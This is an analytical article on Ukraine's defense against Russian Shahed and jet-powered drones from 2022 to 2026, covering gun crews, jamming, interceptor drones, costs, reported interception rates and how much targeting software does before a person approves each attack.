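# Lessons from Ukraine's counter-drone war for autonomous air defense

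## Shahed attacks and Ukraine's layered air defense, 2022 to 2024

Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations with cheap explosive drones since September 2022, the seventh month of its full-scale invasion. Ukraine fought them first with guns, jamming and missiles, then with small interceptor drones that a pilot steers into the target, and since late 2025 with interceptors that can find and chase a target themselves. Its experience is now evidence in a wider argument about how much of a shoot-down an autonomous weapon should carry out and whether a person has to approve each one. The baseline for that argument is the period up to the end of 2024, when machines already did much of the detecting and guided the missiles, people chose the targets, and Ukraine's worst shortage was of missiles.

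### The drone

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that flies to a point on the ground and explodes there. *From Shahed to Geran*, a 2026 history of the weapon from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places the first shipment to Russia in mid-August 2022. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces near Kupiansk, in the northeast, recovered wreckage marked with the Russian name Geran-2. That early model had a triangular wing, a 50-horsepower piston engine and a satellite navigation receiver, with an inertial unit to hold the course when the signal failed. It followed a route programmed before launch and had no link to an operator.

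Terzi and Khomovska, analysts at the Snake Island Institute in Ukraine, a defense research center, put the range of early Shaheds at 900 to 2,000 km and their top speed at about 200 km/h. Published figures for the warhead's weight run from 40 to 54 kg, much less than a cruise missile carries.

The Shahed's price is less certain. Leaked documents from the negotiations with Iran show $193,000 apiece for an order of 6,000, but Russia soon began building the drone itself, at the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan and later at a second plant in Izhevsk. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, halfway between the lowest outside estimate ($20,000) and the often cited $50,000, and describes that figure as on the high side, given how crudely Russia was by then assembling the engines. A British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone in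 2022 estimated $80,000.

Producing Shaheds at home allowed Russia to expand its attacks. According to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*, Russia launched fewer than ten Shaheds in September 2022 and about 250 in October. Between September and December 2024, it launched more one-way attack drones than in the previous 23 months combined.

### The layers of the defense

Ukraine entered the war with about 250 launchers for the Soviet S-300 missile and 72 for the shorter-ranged Buk. Russia makes the missiles for both, so Ukraine could barely replace the ones it fired. On 10 October 2022, Russia sent 84 missiles and 24 drones at the power grid in a single attack. In response, Ukrainian commanders settled on using the cheapest weapon that could reach each kind of target.

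Western medium-range missile systems, the German IRIS-T and the American-supplied NASAMS, arrived that autumn. They have a range of about 40 km and are suited to shooting down cruise missiles and aircraft. Fighter jets engaged some of the same targets, and American-made F-16s joined the older Soviet-made jets in summer 2024. Helicopter crews hunted Shaheds with machine guns where crews on the ground couldn't see the drones or didn't have time to engage them.

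Ukraine relied mainly on guns against drones. In July 2022, Germany began delivering the Gepard, an armored vehicle with its own radar and twin 35 mm cannons. Mobile fire groups were far more numerous. Each had four to eight people on a light vehicle with a heavy machine gun, a 23 mm cannon or a shoulder-fired missile. When the alarm sounded, they drove to a position on the drones' likely route. Many members were volunteers with ordinary jobs. Their guns reach an altitude of only 1.5 to 1.8 km, which was enough while Shaheds flew low.

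The drones were hard to detect because they flew low, where terrain hid them from radar, and because S-300 and Buk radars were designed for faster, higher and larger targets. To help find them, Ukraine used a phone app, ePPO, through which civilians report what they see or hear, and a network of microphones that pick up the Shahed's engine. By 2025 the network had more than 14,000 sensors at $400 to $1,000 each, for a total cost of about one to four Patriot missiles.

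Electronic warfare disrupts the drone's navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, so the drone flies steadily to the wrong place. Ukraine's Pokrova system spoofs satellite signals over wide areas, and people's phones sometimes show the wrong location during an alert. In the attack of 5 September 2024, some drones turned back toward Russia or strayed into Belarus.

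None of this helps against a ballistic missile. The Iskander-M, the main Russian type, travels at more than 2 km a second, over thirty times the speed of a Shahed, and can maneuver as it dives. The Soviet batteries had neither the radar nor the missiles to intercept it, and NASAMS and IRIS-T were designed for slower targets. The American Patriot, which reached Ukraine in April 2023, has a radar built for steep, fast trajectories and an interceptor, the PAC-3, that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that no other system in Ukrainian service can intercept the Iskander-M (*Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, 2026). Ukraine had only seven or eight Patriot batteries in January 2026, and too few missiles for them. The gap has not closed. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic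 missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) reported that Ukraine stopped 7 percent of ballistic missiles that October.

### Why a hit can still lose the exchange

Each PAC-3 MSE, the current version of the interceptor, cost about $4.1 million when Washington was preparing to send the first battery, according to CSIS's *Patriot to Ukraine* (December 2022). The older PAC-2 cost about half as much. CSIS's cost study puts the AIM-9X, one of the missiles NASAMS fires, at slightly over $1 million. Terzi and Khomovska estimate a Gepard round at $600 and the need at 7 to 11 rounds per drone. Set against a $35,000 Shahed, and assuming one missile per drone, the sums come out like this:

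| Weapon | Cost of one shoot-down | Shaheds for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, PAC-3 MSE | $4.1 million | 117 |
| Patriot, PAC-2 | about $2 million | 59 |
| NASAMS, AIM-9X | about $1 million | 29 |
| Gepard, 7–11 rounds | $4,200–6,600 | less than one fifth of a drone |

Even if a Patriot crew never missed, it would spend more than 100 times as much as the attacker. At the old import price of $193,000 per Shahed, the ratio would still be 21 to 1.

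The transformer or apartment block that a Patriot missile saves from a Shahed may well be worth more than the missile, so comparing the missile's price with the drone's can be misleading. *Patriot to Ukraine* accepts this reasoning for cruise missiles aimed at sensitive targets, but describes a $4 million shot at a $50,000 Shahed as probably not justified. Supply is a constraint whatever the target is worth. Lockheed Martin built roughly 500 PAC-3 MSE missiles in 2024 for all Patriot operators worldwide, while Alabuga alone produced 5,760 Shahed-type drones in the first nine months of that year. Each Patriot missile fired at a drone leaves one fewer to use against Iskanders.

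Shahed attacks appear cost-effective for Russia even with heavy losses. If one drone in ten gets through, each target struck costs ten drones, or $350,000. CSIS estimates that the cheapest Russian missile costs around $1 million per target struck.

Ukraine stopped Shaheds mostly with guns and jamming, not with missiles as expensive as the Patriot's. CSIS declined to calculate an overall exchange ratio because the data do not show which weapon stopped which drone. A later CSIS brief, *Drone Saturation* (2025), judges that Ukraine had kept the ratio in its favor but had run down its expensive Western interceptors. That seems the fairest reading, and the depletion of those interceptors was a bigger problem than their cost.

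### Where a person decides

Every shoot-down follows the same steps: detect, identify, choose the target, approve, launch, approach and hit. For a mobile fire group at night, microphones, a radar or reports from ePPO users first produce a track on a map. People judge that it is a Shahed and not a cruise missile or a Ukrainian helicopter, and a command post passes the track to the crew whose sector the drone will cross. The crew finds the drone by ear, searchlight or thermal sight, and someone approves the engagement by deciding to fire. The gunner then aims by hand until the drone falls or passes out of range.

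Patriot automates much more of the engagement. Terzi and Khomovska describe its sequence as detection, identification and decision, launch, then guidance updates until the intercept. One radar finds the target, tracks it and guides the missile. The decision comes before launch, and nobody steers the missile afterwards.

The usual terms for these arrangements come from a US Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarizes. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without human approval or supervision.

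The definitions depend on who selects and engages the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A fire-and-forget missile therefore counts as human in the loop, because a person picked its target before launch. Software can control the whole approach and the hit without changing the category. The directive also lets an operator select a specific group of targets, so a single approval may cover several drones.

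A machine-gun crew is clearly in the loop, and so is a Patriot battery as long as its operators decide when to launch. Spoofing is hard to classify this way because an operator switches on a false signal over an area, and it misleads any unprotected receivers there without anyone choosing a particular drone.

The time available for approval depends on the target's speed. A Shahed takes three minutes to fly 10 km, while an Iskander takes five seconds or less. Human judgment therefore rarely limited the defense against single drones in these years. Finding the drone and having a gun underneath it were harder. Mass attacks put more strain on people because drones and decoys cluttered the radar screens while commanders decided where to use their best missiles.

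### The record, and who kept it

Ukraine reported stopping 71 percent of Shaheds in September 2022, but that figure is based on fewer than ten drones. It reported 89 percent that December and 82 percent in December 2023. The monthly rate was 77 percent in February 2024 and reached 97 percent that May. The reported rate for missiles was lower, at 48 percent in January 2024, when American aid had stalled and interceptors were scarce, and 69 percent in December 2024. CSIS found that under 10 percent of Shaheds hit their targets between late September 2022 and late December 2024.

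Nearly all of this data comes from Ukraine's air force, which posts its counts of launches and interceptions on social media. Terzi and Khomovska use a dataset that Petro Ivaniuk compiled from these posts, as does CSIS, so their agreement does not independently confirm the counts. A government at war has reasons to report success, and outsiders cannot count the drones themselves.

The 2024 drone rates include drones recorded as "locationally lost", which disappeared from tracking without anyone shooting them down. Including them is reasonable, since a spoofed drone that ends up in a field has failed, but it means the rates cover drones stopped by any means and are a poor measure of marksmanship. The dataset also lists nearly every one-way attack drone under "Shahed-136/131", including cheaper models and unarmed decoys. If many of the drones that Ukraine stopped were decoys, a larger share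 of the armed ones got through than the headline rate suggests. This problem affects the figures for the end of 2024 more than those for the spring, since Russia began using decoys widely only that autumn.

Damage can also grow while the interception rate stays high. CSIS's count of regional damage reports, which its researchers checked against open sources, rose from 358 in 2023 to 650 in 2024. By March 2025 Russia was launching around 1,100 Shaheds a week and about 110 were hitting something, nearly ten times the previous year's weekly average. One in ten was still getting through, but Russia was launching far more of them.

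The rise in the interception rate to 97 percent has competing explanations. Terzi and Khomovska credit the growth of the cheap layers as a whole, and the air force attributed more than 80 percent of shoot-downs between January and late June 2024 to mobile fire groups. CSIS points to the drone's antenna. Russia had been fitting its weapons with antennas that combine several receiving elements to cancel out interference. An antenna with four elements can resist three jamming sources, and one with eight can resist seven. An apparent Russian technical report, which a Ukrainian analyst shared on Telegram, attributes the high interception rate to a flawed eight-element model that was in effect two four-element units side by side. CSIS is not sure that the Geran ever carried that model. If the air force's figure for the fire groups is right, a bad antenna is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

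By January 2025 Russia was nonetheless flying Gerans with the antenna layout the report had recommended, eight elements arranged in a circle, in a unit that came from China. A 16-element version was in use by March. Russia had also used an Iranian-made jet version of the Shahed as early as January 2024 and later built its own. The interceptor drones that Ukraine built to take over work from the gun crews came in 2025. Better antennas made jamming harder, but in early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official still claimed that electronic warfare could neutralize nearly half the Gerans launched on some nights.

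## Interceptor drones flown by pilots, 2025

In 2025 Ukraine's gun crews faced far more Shaheds than before, and many of the drones flew too high to hit. Russia launched 3,681 Shaheds and decoys in the first twenty days of June, against about 600 a month a year earlier, according to Kunyzkyj's *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?* (2025). Army Recognition's *UK and Ukraine to co-produce 2,000 interceptor drones monthly* reported that Ukrainian officials counted nearly 6,900 drones of all kinds in September, more than half of them Shaheds. Ihnat, the air force spokesman, told Kunyzkyj that the drones now came in at about 2 km and that gunfire was only effective below 1 km. Some flew higher, up to 13,000 feet (about 4 km), according to the British land-warfare researcher Jack Watling in RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*. Watling also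 estimates that the mobile fire groups had taken up some 50,000 people, a large number for an army short of soldiers.

In summer 2024, some Ukrainian units began chasing slow Russian reconnaissance drones with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies through a camera and goggles. Oleksandr Vorobiov, an air defense officer in the Third Army Corps, described converting a drone for this work in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion. Vorobiov's team added a small motor to the drone it had been flying into dugouts so that the camera could point up. The team could start intercepting only once it had a radar to locate targets in the air.

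Shaheds were harder to intercept than Orlan reconnaissance drones. They fly much faster than the Orlan's 100 to 140 km/h, and ordinary FPV drones couldn't climb fast enough to catch them reliably. Senior officers doubted that any small drone could. Vorobiov says that at a meeting of corps air defense chiefs in about spring 2025, the head of the meeting asked who believed in intercepting Shaheds this way. Vorobiov, then a junior lieutenant among colonels, was the only one to raise a hand. That June, the Kyiv regional administration credited a single unit with destroying 33 Russian drones in one night.

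### The main types

Four interceptors figure most in accounts of this period:

| Interceptor | Price | Main targets | Who or what steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | about $2,100 | Shaheds and decoys | Pilot |
| P1-SUN | $1,000–3,000 | Shaheds | Pilot; an AI version followed |
| Octopus | just under $3,000 | Shaheds, including low-flying ones | Pilot, then software for the last part |
| Merops | $15,000 | Shaheds and reconnaissance drones | Pilot, with software that finds and locks on to the target |

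Sting is a bullet-shaped quadcopter that carries a thermal camera and can exceed 300 km/h. Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group that began with volunteer funding, makes it. The Ukrainian company SkyFall makes the P1-SUN. Defense News' *NATO nations size up an interceptor drone bazaar* (2026) lists Sting, P1-SUN, Octopus and Bullet as the four Ukrainian-built types that dominate the fleet, and gives a usual price range of $1,000 to $3,000.

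Octopus came out of a British-Ukrainian project. Its developers tested it in 2024 and had it ready for mass production by early 2025, but a dispute inside the Ukrainian government over intellectual property delayed production until autumn, so it was little used that year. dev.ua's *Octopus-100 from TAF Industries is now available for order* gives one manufacturer's price as 117,000 hryvnias per drone. Ten drones with their ground equipment cost 1,574,000 hryvnias, so the equipment is about a quarter of the total.

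Merops is an American interceptor from the company now called Perennial Autonomy, which was founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Defense News dates its first use in Ukraine to June 2024, but the head of a Ukrainian program that trains Merops crews dates it to May 2025. In July 2025 the Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda reported that a Schmidt-backed interceptor, which it did not name, was shooting down more Shaheds than any other drone. Militarnyi's headline, *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors*, restated this as nine-tenths of all Shaheds shot down. That is hard to believe if the drone was Merops. Reports from spring 2026 put its total since mid-2024 at a little over 1,000, and Ukraine was shooting down more Shaheds than that in a month. The figure is plausible only as a share of the Shaheds destroyed by drones, which were still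 few in mid-2025.

The price differences matter because interceptors miss. Ten Stings cost $21,000, so a crew can lose that many against a $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. A Merops crew that needs three drones spends more than the attacker.

### One interception, step by step

A crew has two to four people. A full crew consists of a pilot, a navigator, a technician who fits the explosive, and an engineer who looks after the antennas or the launch catapult. A radar operator finds a target and passes on its position and altitude. The crew commander decides whether the target justifies using a drone and, if so, which kind. After launch, the pilot flies the drone up toward the point where its path should cross the target's.

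The pilot then has to find the Shahed on a screen. In LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), a soldier named Luka, interviewed during Merops training, called shooting one down with an ordinary interceptor a stroke of luck. The pilot has to spot the target from about 200 m, but the programs that predict its path can be off by a kilometer. A well-calibrated radar with a good operator gives much better directions.

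An interceptor flying at 300 km/h closes the last 200 m to a Shahed flying at 200 km/h in about seven seconds from behind, or a second and a half head-on. If it starts 5 km behind, it needs three minutes and 15 km of flight to catch up. Janes gives the range of a comparable German interceptor, made by Tytan Technologies, as only 15 to 20 km. Crews therefore have to be close to the Shahed's route before it arrives, as the gun crews did.

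At the end, the pilot rammed the target or set off the explosive beside it. Taras Tymochko, a consultant to the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, which equips interceptor units, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* that the pilot had to know exactly when to press the button. Machines did most of the detecting, and people did nearly everything else. Approval was hardly a separate step, since the pilot approved the attack by steering the drone into the target.

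### What held the crews back

Tymochko said in June 2025 that the biggest problem was training. Ukraine had very few training centers for interceptor pilots, so experienced units taught their neighbors and did less intercepting themselves. At one Kyiv academy, pilots needed about a month to learn to control a drone at high speed, and a beginner might then use up ten drones on one target. Practice made interceptions cheaper. Come Back Alive's rough estimate of the cost per reconnaissance drone shot down, including all equipment, fell from 300,000 hryvnias in autumn 2024 to 245,000 (about $5,900) in spring 2025, even though the charity kept adding inexperienced units.

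Radar was the other bottleneck. Imported sets were available, but Russian forces hunted them, and the wait for one Ukrainian model had grown from six months to thirteen in half a year. Interceptors had helped to close the gap above the guns' reach, but as they spread and Ukraine cut back its machine-gun crews, Russia sent some Shaheds low again, where radar coverage was poor. Watling notes that interception is much harder at low altitude because of the clutter behind the target and the unreliable connection to the supporting radar.

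The radio link also slightly delays both the video the pilot sees and the corrections the drone receives. At 300 km/h, an interceptor travels more than 8 m in a tenth of a second. Jamming can cut the video altogether. Volodymyr Zinovsky, chief executive of TAF Industries, which builds Octopus under license, says in dev.ua's *TAF Industries told how they managed to "rock" the Octopus interceptor* that some Shaheds reportedly carry jammers for this purpose.

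Crews disagree about how well interceptors work in bad weather. The head of the Merops training program told LB.ua that no camera had yet coped with bad conditions. An instructor there objected, having flown in hail, heavy snow and fog, but with drones that had no automatic target acquisition. If that experience is typical, poor visibility hinders an automated interceptor more than it hinders a good pilot.

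Russian reconnaissance drones carried radio sensors and rear cameras that warned their operators of an interceptor, and Ukrainian pilots learned to approach from the camera's blind side. Then, in July and August 2025, Russia also fitted Shaheds with evasion technology. The Merops engineers took two weeks to find a way to counter it, according to the head of the training program.

### How much the software did

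Better software might ease the problems of pilot skill, radio delay and evasion. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025, examined how far such software had come. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar found no fully autonomous warfare, meaning systems that pursue a goal with little or no supervision in a complex environment. Software performed separate functions, such as recognizing a target or steering the last stretch, and people decided whether to attack.

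Even these functions were rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. The study reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. However, some of the people interviewed sell the technology, and the figures do not come from interceptors chasing Shaheds.

In an interview about the study (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*), Bondar said that Ukrainian forces left the final decision to people because the software made too many mistakes. A drone with one chip for recognizing targets and another for flying to them could already attack by itself. In one case, however, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not delegate such decisions.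 Bondar described the human check as more a safety measure than an ethical one, and added that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI.

This reason is weaker for air defense, since a Shahed looks nothing like a Ukrainian soldier. It still applies because Ukrainian drones and helicopters also fly in the same airspace, and Tymochko acknowledged friendly-fire incidents among interceptor units. Tymochko's remedy was closer coordination with neighboring units.

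By October 2025 Bondar had singled out interception as a job for software. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Bondar argued that software could adjust to a maneuvering Shahed faster than an operator who depends on a delayed radio link and cannot feel gusts of wind. That argument is compatible with the March study. Bondar called the task "just execution" because a person has already chosen the target and the machine only has to reach it.

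The following April, Vorobiov described a failure that tempers that optimism. Interceptor software trained to find Shaheds against the sky did well until it had to spot one from above, against a forest. It lost the target at about 50 m, though a person watching the same picture could still see it. More training examples may fix this failure, but Russia was changing how Shaheds flew, and each change could put the drone against a background the software had not been trained on.

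Bondar also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, since manufacturers need to set themselves apart. Several makers and suppliers made modest claims that year. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, said the firm was not pursuing full autonomy and pointed out that Tesla, with far more resources, had spent ten years on self-driving without a product people could fully trust. Tymochko thought one-command interception was possible, but said that automatic launch, target acquisition and engagement existed only as separate systems from different companies. Tymochko saw no direct battlefield demand for letting one operator handle several drones, and little need to automate steering for a pilot who had done it a thousand times. That is reasonable for a veteran, but most of the pilots Ukraine still needed would be beginners.

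Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs The Fourth Law, which makes AI vision modules for drones, and Odd Systems, which was testing its own interceptor. He told the Kyiv Independent that interceptors still relied on FPV technology and that most Ukrainian ones lacked the AI that Merops had. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in saying so, but Dmytro, a soldier in Luka's crew, also noticed the difference. He said Merops made the job 50 percent easier because the drone found the target and locked on from farther away. Merops was still piloted. AFP's *NATO trials new anti-drone defences to ward off Russia* (2025) reported that a pilot guided it to its target in a demonstration in Poland that November.

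The Fourth Law later offered a $300 targeting module for interceptors, with a stated detection accuracy of 80 percent. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*, the pilot still chose the direction of approach, and the company planned to add automatic strike decisions.

### Does Octopus need approval?

Octopus had guidance software from the start. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, also credits it with detecting and destroying Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The commentary presents Octopus as an example of supervised autonomy, which would put the human on the loop, but gives no source for this.

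The organizations that ordered and build the drone describe more limited autonomy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence procures 8,000 Octopus interceptors for the Defence Forces* mentions only "automatic terminal guidance". The General Staff, in Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*, refers to a target-tracking module with elements of AI. Watling also describes the drone as autonomous only in the terminal phase, when it uses image recognition to steer itself. Zinovsky says the homing system "slightly reduces the requirements for operators" and lets the drone reach its target when jamming starts. TAF expects beginners to learn FPV flying before they train on Octopus, which suggests that the drone still needs a pilot.

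On this evidence, Octopus is a piloted interceptor with terminal guidance and a human in the loop. The commentary may have meant that nobody approves anything in the last seconds, but the same is true of a fire-and-forget missile. The official descriptions do not discuss approval, so they do not rule out a more autonomous mode. Rozouvan's *UK to provide Ukraine with thousands of Octopus interceptor UAVs each month* also cites the British defense ministry as saying that the makers update the design every six weeks.

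## Automated interception and faster Russian drones, 2026

In 2026 Ukrainian companies extended automation from the last seconds of an interception to most of the flight. The two best-documented systems are an interceptor from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv startup, and SkyFall's P1-SUN Long, a version of the P1-SUN that recognizes and follows Shaheds by itself. A person still decides whether either one attacks. Both were designed to intercept propeller-driven Shaheds, but that summer Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones that could outrun both interceptors.

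### MaXon's interceptor

Oleksiy Solntsev, who founded MaXon in early 2025, chose to automate the whole flight partly because piloted interceptors did much worse in bad weather or with a less skilled pilot (Defence Blog, *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit*, 2026, summarizing an interview in the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media). His other reason was that a crew could engage only one target at a time, while Shaheds were arriving in clusters. Other companies had already automated the final homing run, but a sergeant who leads an anti-drone platoon told Defender Media that the harder part was getting the interceptor to a position where homing could work.

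The operator presses two buttons. The first launches the interceptor, a small fixed-wing aircraft that climbs to a set altitude and waits. It can stay in the air for up to 70 minutes. The operator then picks a Shahed from the radar tracks on a screen and presses Start. The interceptor flies to the target on autopilot, navigating by beacons and its own sensors so that satellite jamming doesn't stop it. At the end of the flight, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the Shahed and steers the interceptor into it. The tracks come from Ukraine's radar network, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet.

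The interceptor therefore launches before anyone has chosen a target, and pressing Start is the approval. razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* adds that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment before impact. This keeps a human in the loop and adds a veto. The veto is useful only while the operator has a working link to the interceptor and is still watching it, which would be harder to ensure with ten interceptors in the air than with one.

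Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced the system on 8 June, after combat tests in Kharkiv region, and said it automated 95 percent of the interception. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, applies that figure to the full cycle from launch to destruction. Defence Blog instead describes 90 to 95 percent "autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor manual corrections. The ministry's reading is more plausible, because a success rate of 90 to 95 percent requires at least ten attempts and Solntsev claimed only "several" confirmed kills. But an interception has no natural unit of measurement, so the figure is best read as "nearly all".

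DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, dates the first confirmed interceptions to the day of the announcement. They probably happened earlier, since Brave1, the government technology cluster that supported MaXon, had reported on the system on 22 May. Razomua.media points out that the interceptions came in tests against single targets, so MaXon has not yet shown that the system can handle the clusters of targets it was built for. Solntsev's estimate that 20 to 25 systems could protect all of Kyiv is a calculation rather than a test result.

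The interceptor costs $3,500, somewhat more than most piloted ones, but it reduces the need for pilots, whom Ukraine is short of. In June, MaXon was still preparing its first order. Solntsev also wants one operator to run several launch stations from tens or hundreds of kilometers away, much as a Patriot command post directs separate launchers.

### P1-SUN Long

SkyFall left more of the flying to the pilot. In a June report for the New York Times, which Low (2026) reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, Maria Varenikova described a demonstration in a forest in central Ukraine. The pilot launched the interceptor and steered it toward a replica Shahed. The software spotted the target long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot kept flying until the shape was clear, ordered the software to follow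 the target, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough to hit the target, the pilot pressed a button to order the strike.

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives the detection range as up to 800 m, while SkyFall claims up to 1 km, depending on the optics, in Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* (2026). RBC-Ukraine also describes a single confirmation, after which the drone locks on, tracks and destroys the target. The demonstration had two confirmations, one to follow the target and one to strike it. In both cases, a person approves the attack after the drone has found its target, whereas MaXon's operator approves it before the interceptor sets off toward the Shahed.

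SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, more examples than exercises with replicas could have supplied. It also used simulations and a device that reproduces a Shahed's heat signature, according to *Ukraine Unveils AI-Powered P1-SUN Long Drone That Spots Shaheds Faster* (Khomenko, 2026).

SkyFall counts dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds since November 2025. It also says that P1-SUN interceptors of all versions shot down more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months, as Konyk (2026) reports in *Ukrainian-made P1-SUN interceptors*. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, the software helped with under 3 percent of them. The total is also uncertain. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), a data review for the Ukrainian outlet Texty, says that Ukrainian interceptors of every make had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May, so either SkyFall overcounted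 or the review missed many kills.

A more automated P1-SUN was at the proof-of-concept stage in June. The pilot would press launch to approve the operation, and the drone would take off, find its target and destroy it. SkyFall expects one pilot to manage ten or more interceptors this way. SkyFall is also testing automatic launch when radar detects an attack.

### Jet-powered Gerans

Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. Estimates of their speed vary. DroneXL gives 400 to 500 km/h for the Geran-3 and Geran-4, compared with about 185 km/h for the propeller-driven Geran-2, while Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) gives 500 to 600 km/h for the Geran-4. A SkyFall spokesperson told Janes that radar showed an average top speed of 400 km/h, and that the drones could not sustain this speed without running out of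 fuel (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*, 2026). SkyFall was selling an interceptor with a top speed of 370 km/h, so it had an interest in a low estimate, but differences between models and between top and cruising speeds could explain much of the variation.

Unlike the first Shaheds, some Gerans carry a camera and a radio link, so a Russian operator can watch the video and steer. The operator can change the drone's course or target late in its flight, which makes it harder to predict where an interceptor should meet it. However, Ukraine can try to jam the link.

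The faster drones cut gun crews' time to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed explains only part of this tenfold drop, since a 500 km/h drone is less than three times as fast as a Geran-2. In October, crews near Kyiv described the other reasons to Moroziuk (2026), in *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up*. They can hear a propeller-driven Shahed coming, but a jet may be almost overhead before its sound reaches them. The jet also flies higher, so less of its path is within range of a gun.

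One machine gunner, Volodymyr, told Moroziuk that he had five seconds to fire as much as possible and that working out how far to lead the target was harder than shooting. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile had as little as 20 seconds for some targets. Both must also stay within set firing sectors to protect civilians and friendly aircraft. Some crews never get to fire, as when the commander of a machine-gun unit followed by the Associated Press saw a red marker move quickly across a tablet and looked up to find the drone already out of reach (ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026)).

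### What a two-second approval costs

The effect of waiting for a person to confirm a target depends on how fast the interceptor and target approach each other. Suppose the interceptor detects the target at 800 m and the pilot takes two seconds to confirm it. An interceptor speed of 300 km/h is realistic. SkyFall gives 310 km/h for the standard P1-SUN, and MaXon's interceptor can reach 300 km/h for several minutes, though it normally pursues at 200 to 250 km/h. The time available is the distance divided by the closing speed.

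| Situation | Closing speed | Time available | Share used by two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing a Geran-2 at 185 km/h, from 800 m | 115 km/h | 25 s | 8% |
| Meeting a Geran-2 head-on, from 800 m | 485 km/h | 5.9 s | 34% |
| Meeting a 500 km/h jet drone head-on, from 800 m | 800 km/h | 3.6 s | 56% |
| Meeting the same jet drone, approved at 10 km | 800 km/h | 45 s | 4% |
| Chasing a 500 km/h jet drone | none | never catches it | – |

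The two seconds a pilot takes to confirm hardly matter in a chase behind a Geran-2, because the interceptor keeps gaining while the pilot decides, and a pilot who wants longer can follow the drone and strike later. When an interceptor meets a jet drone head-on, the software has only 1.6 seconds after the confirmation to correct its course, and an interceptor that misses has to turn around behind a target it cannot catch. Even a Geran-2 leaves less than six seconds when it comes from the front.

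The delay matters much less if the operator approves the attack earlier, based on the radar track. MaXon's sequence already works this way. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives the tracking range of one type of radar in Ukrainian service as 10 to 35 km. Even at 10 km, two seconds is a small part of the time left. But the operator has to decide without a camera picture, relying on the radar and the command post to have distinguished a Geran from a friendly aircraft. Software does the final visual check. Early approval also requires a radar that detects the target in time, and Ukraine's radar coverage is still far from complete.

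The interceptor in the last row of the table flies at 300 km/h, so it falls back about 56 m every second when chasing a 500 km/h jet drone, even if its software can attack without human approval. Its only chance is to start ahead of the drone. In the 72 seconds the drone takes to cover 10 km, the interceptor covers 6 km, and part of that distance is spent climbing.

In July, SkyFall responded with the P1-SUN JetKiller, the 370 km/h model it described to Janes. The JetKiller is also too slow to catch a drone flying at 400 km/h, so crews use it once the Geran slows down to save fuel. Euromaidan Press reported that General Cherry, another Ukrainian manufacturer, had fitted its Bullet interceptor with a chemical accelerator for chasing drones at 500 to 600 km/h. MaXon said it was working on upgrades for jet targets. All of this work is on propulsion, and a company can do it without changing who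 approves the attack.

### Interception rates to December 2026

Ukraine was doing well against propeller-driven drones when jet-powered ones arrived. Euromaidan Press reported in June that Russia was losing 95 percent of its Shaheds. Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11 to 17 May. Harasym and colleagues found that launches then fell noticeably while Ukraine's interception rate stayed high. From June, the gap between launches and shoot-downs widened again. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jet drones.

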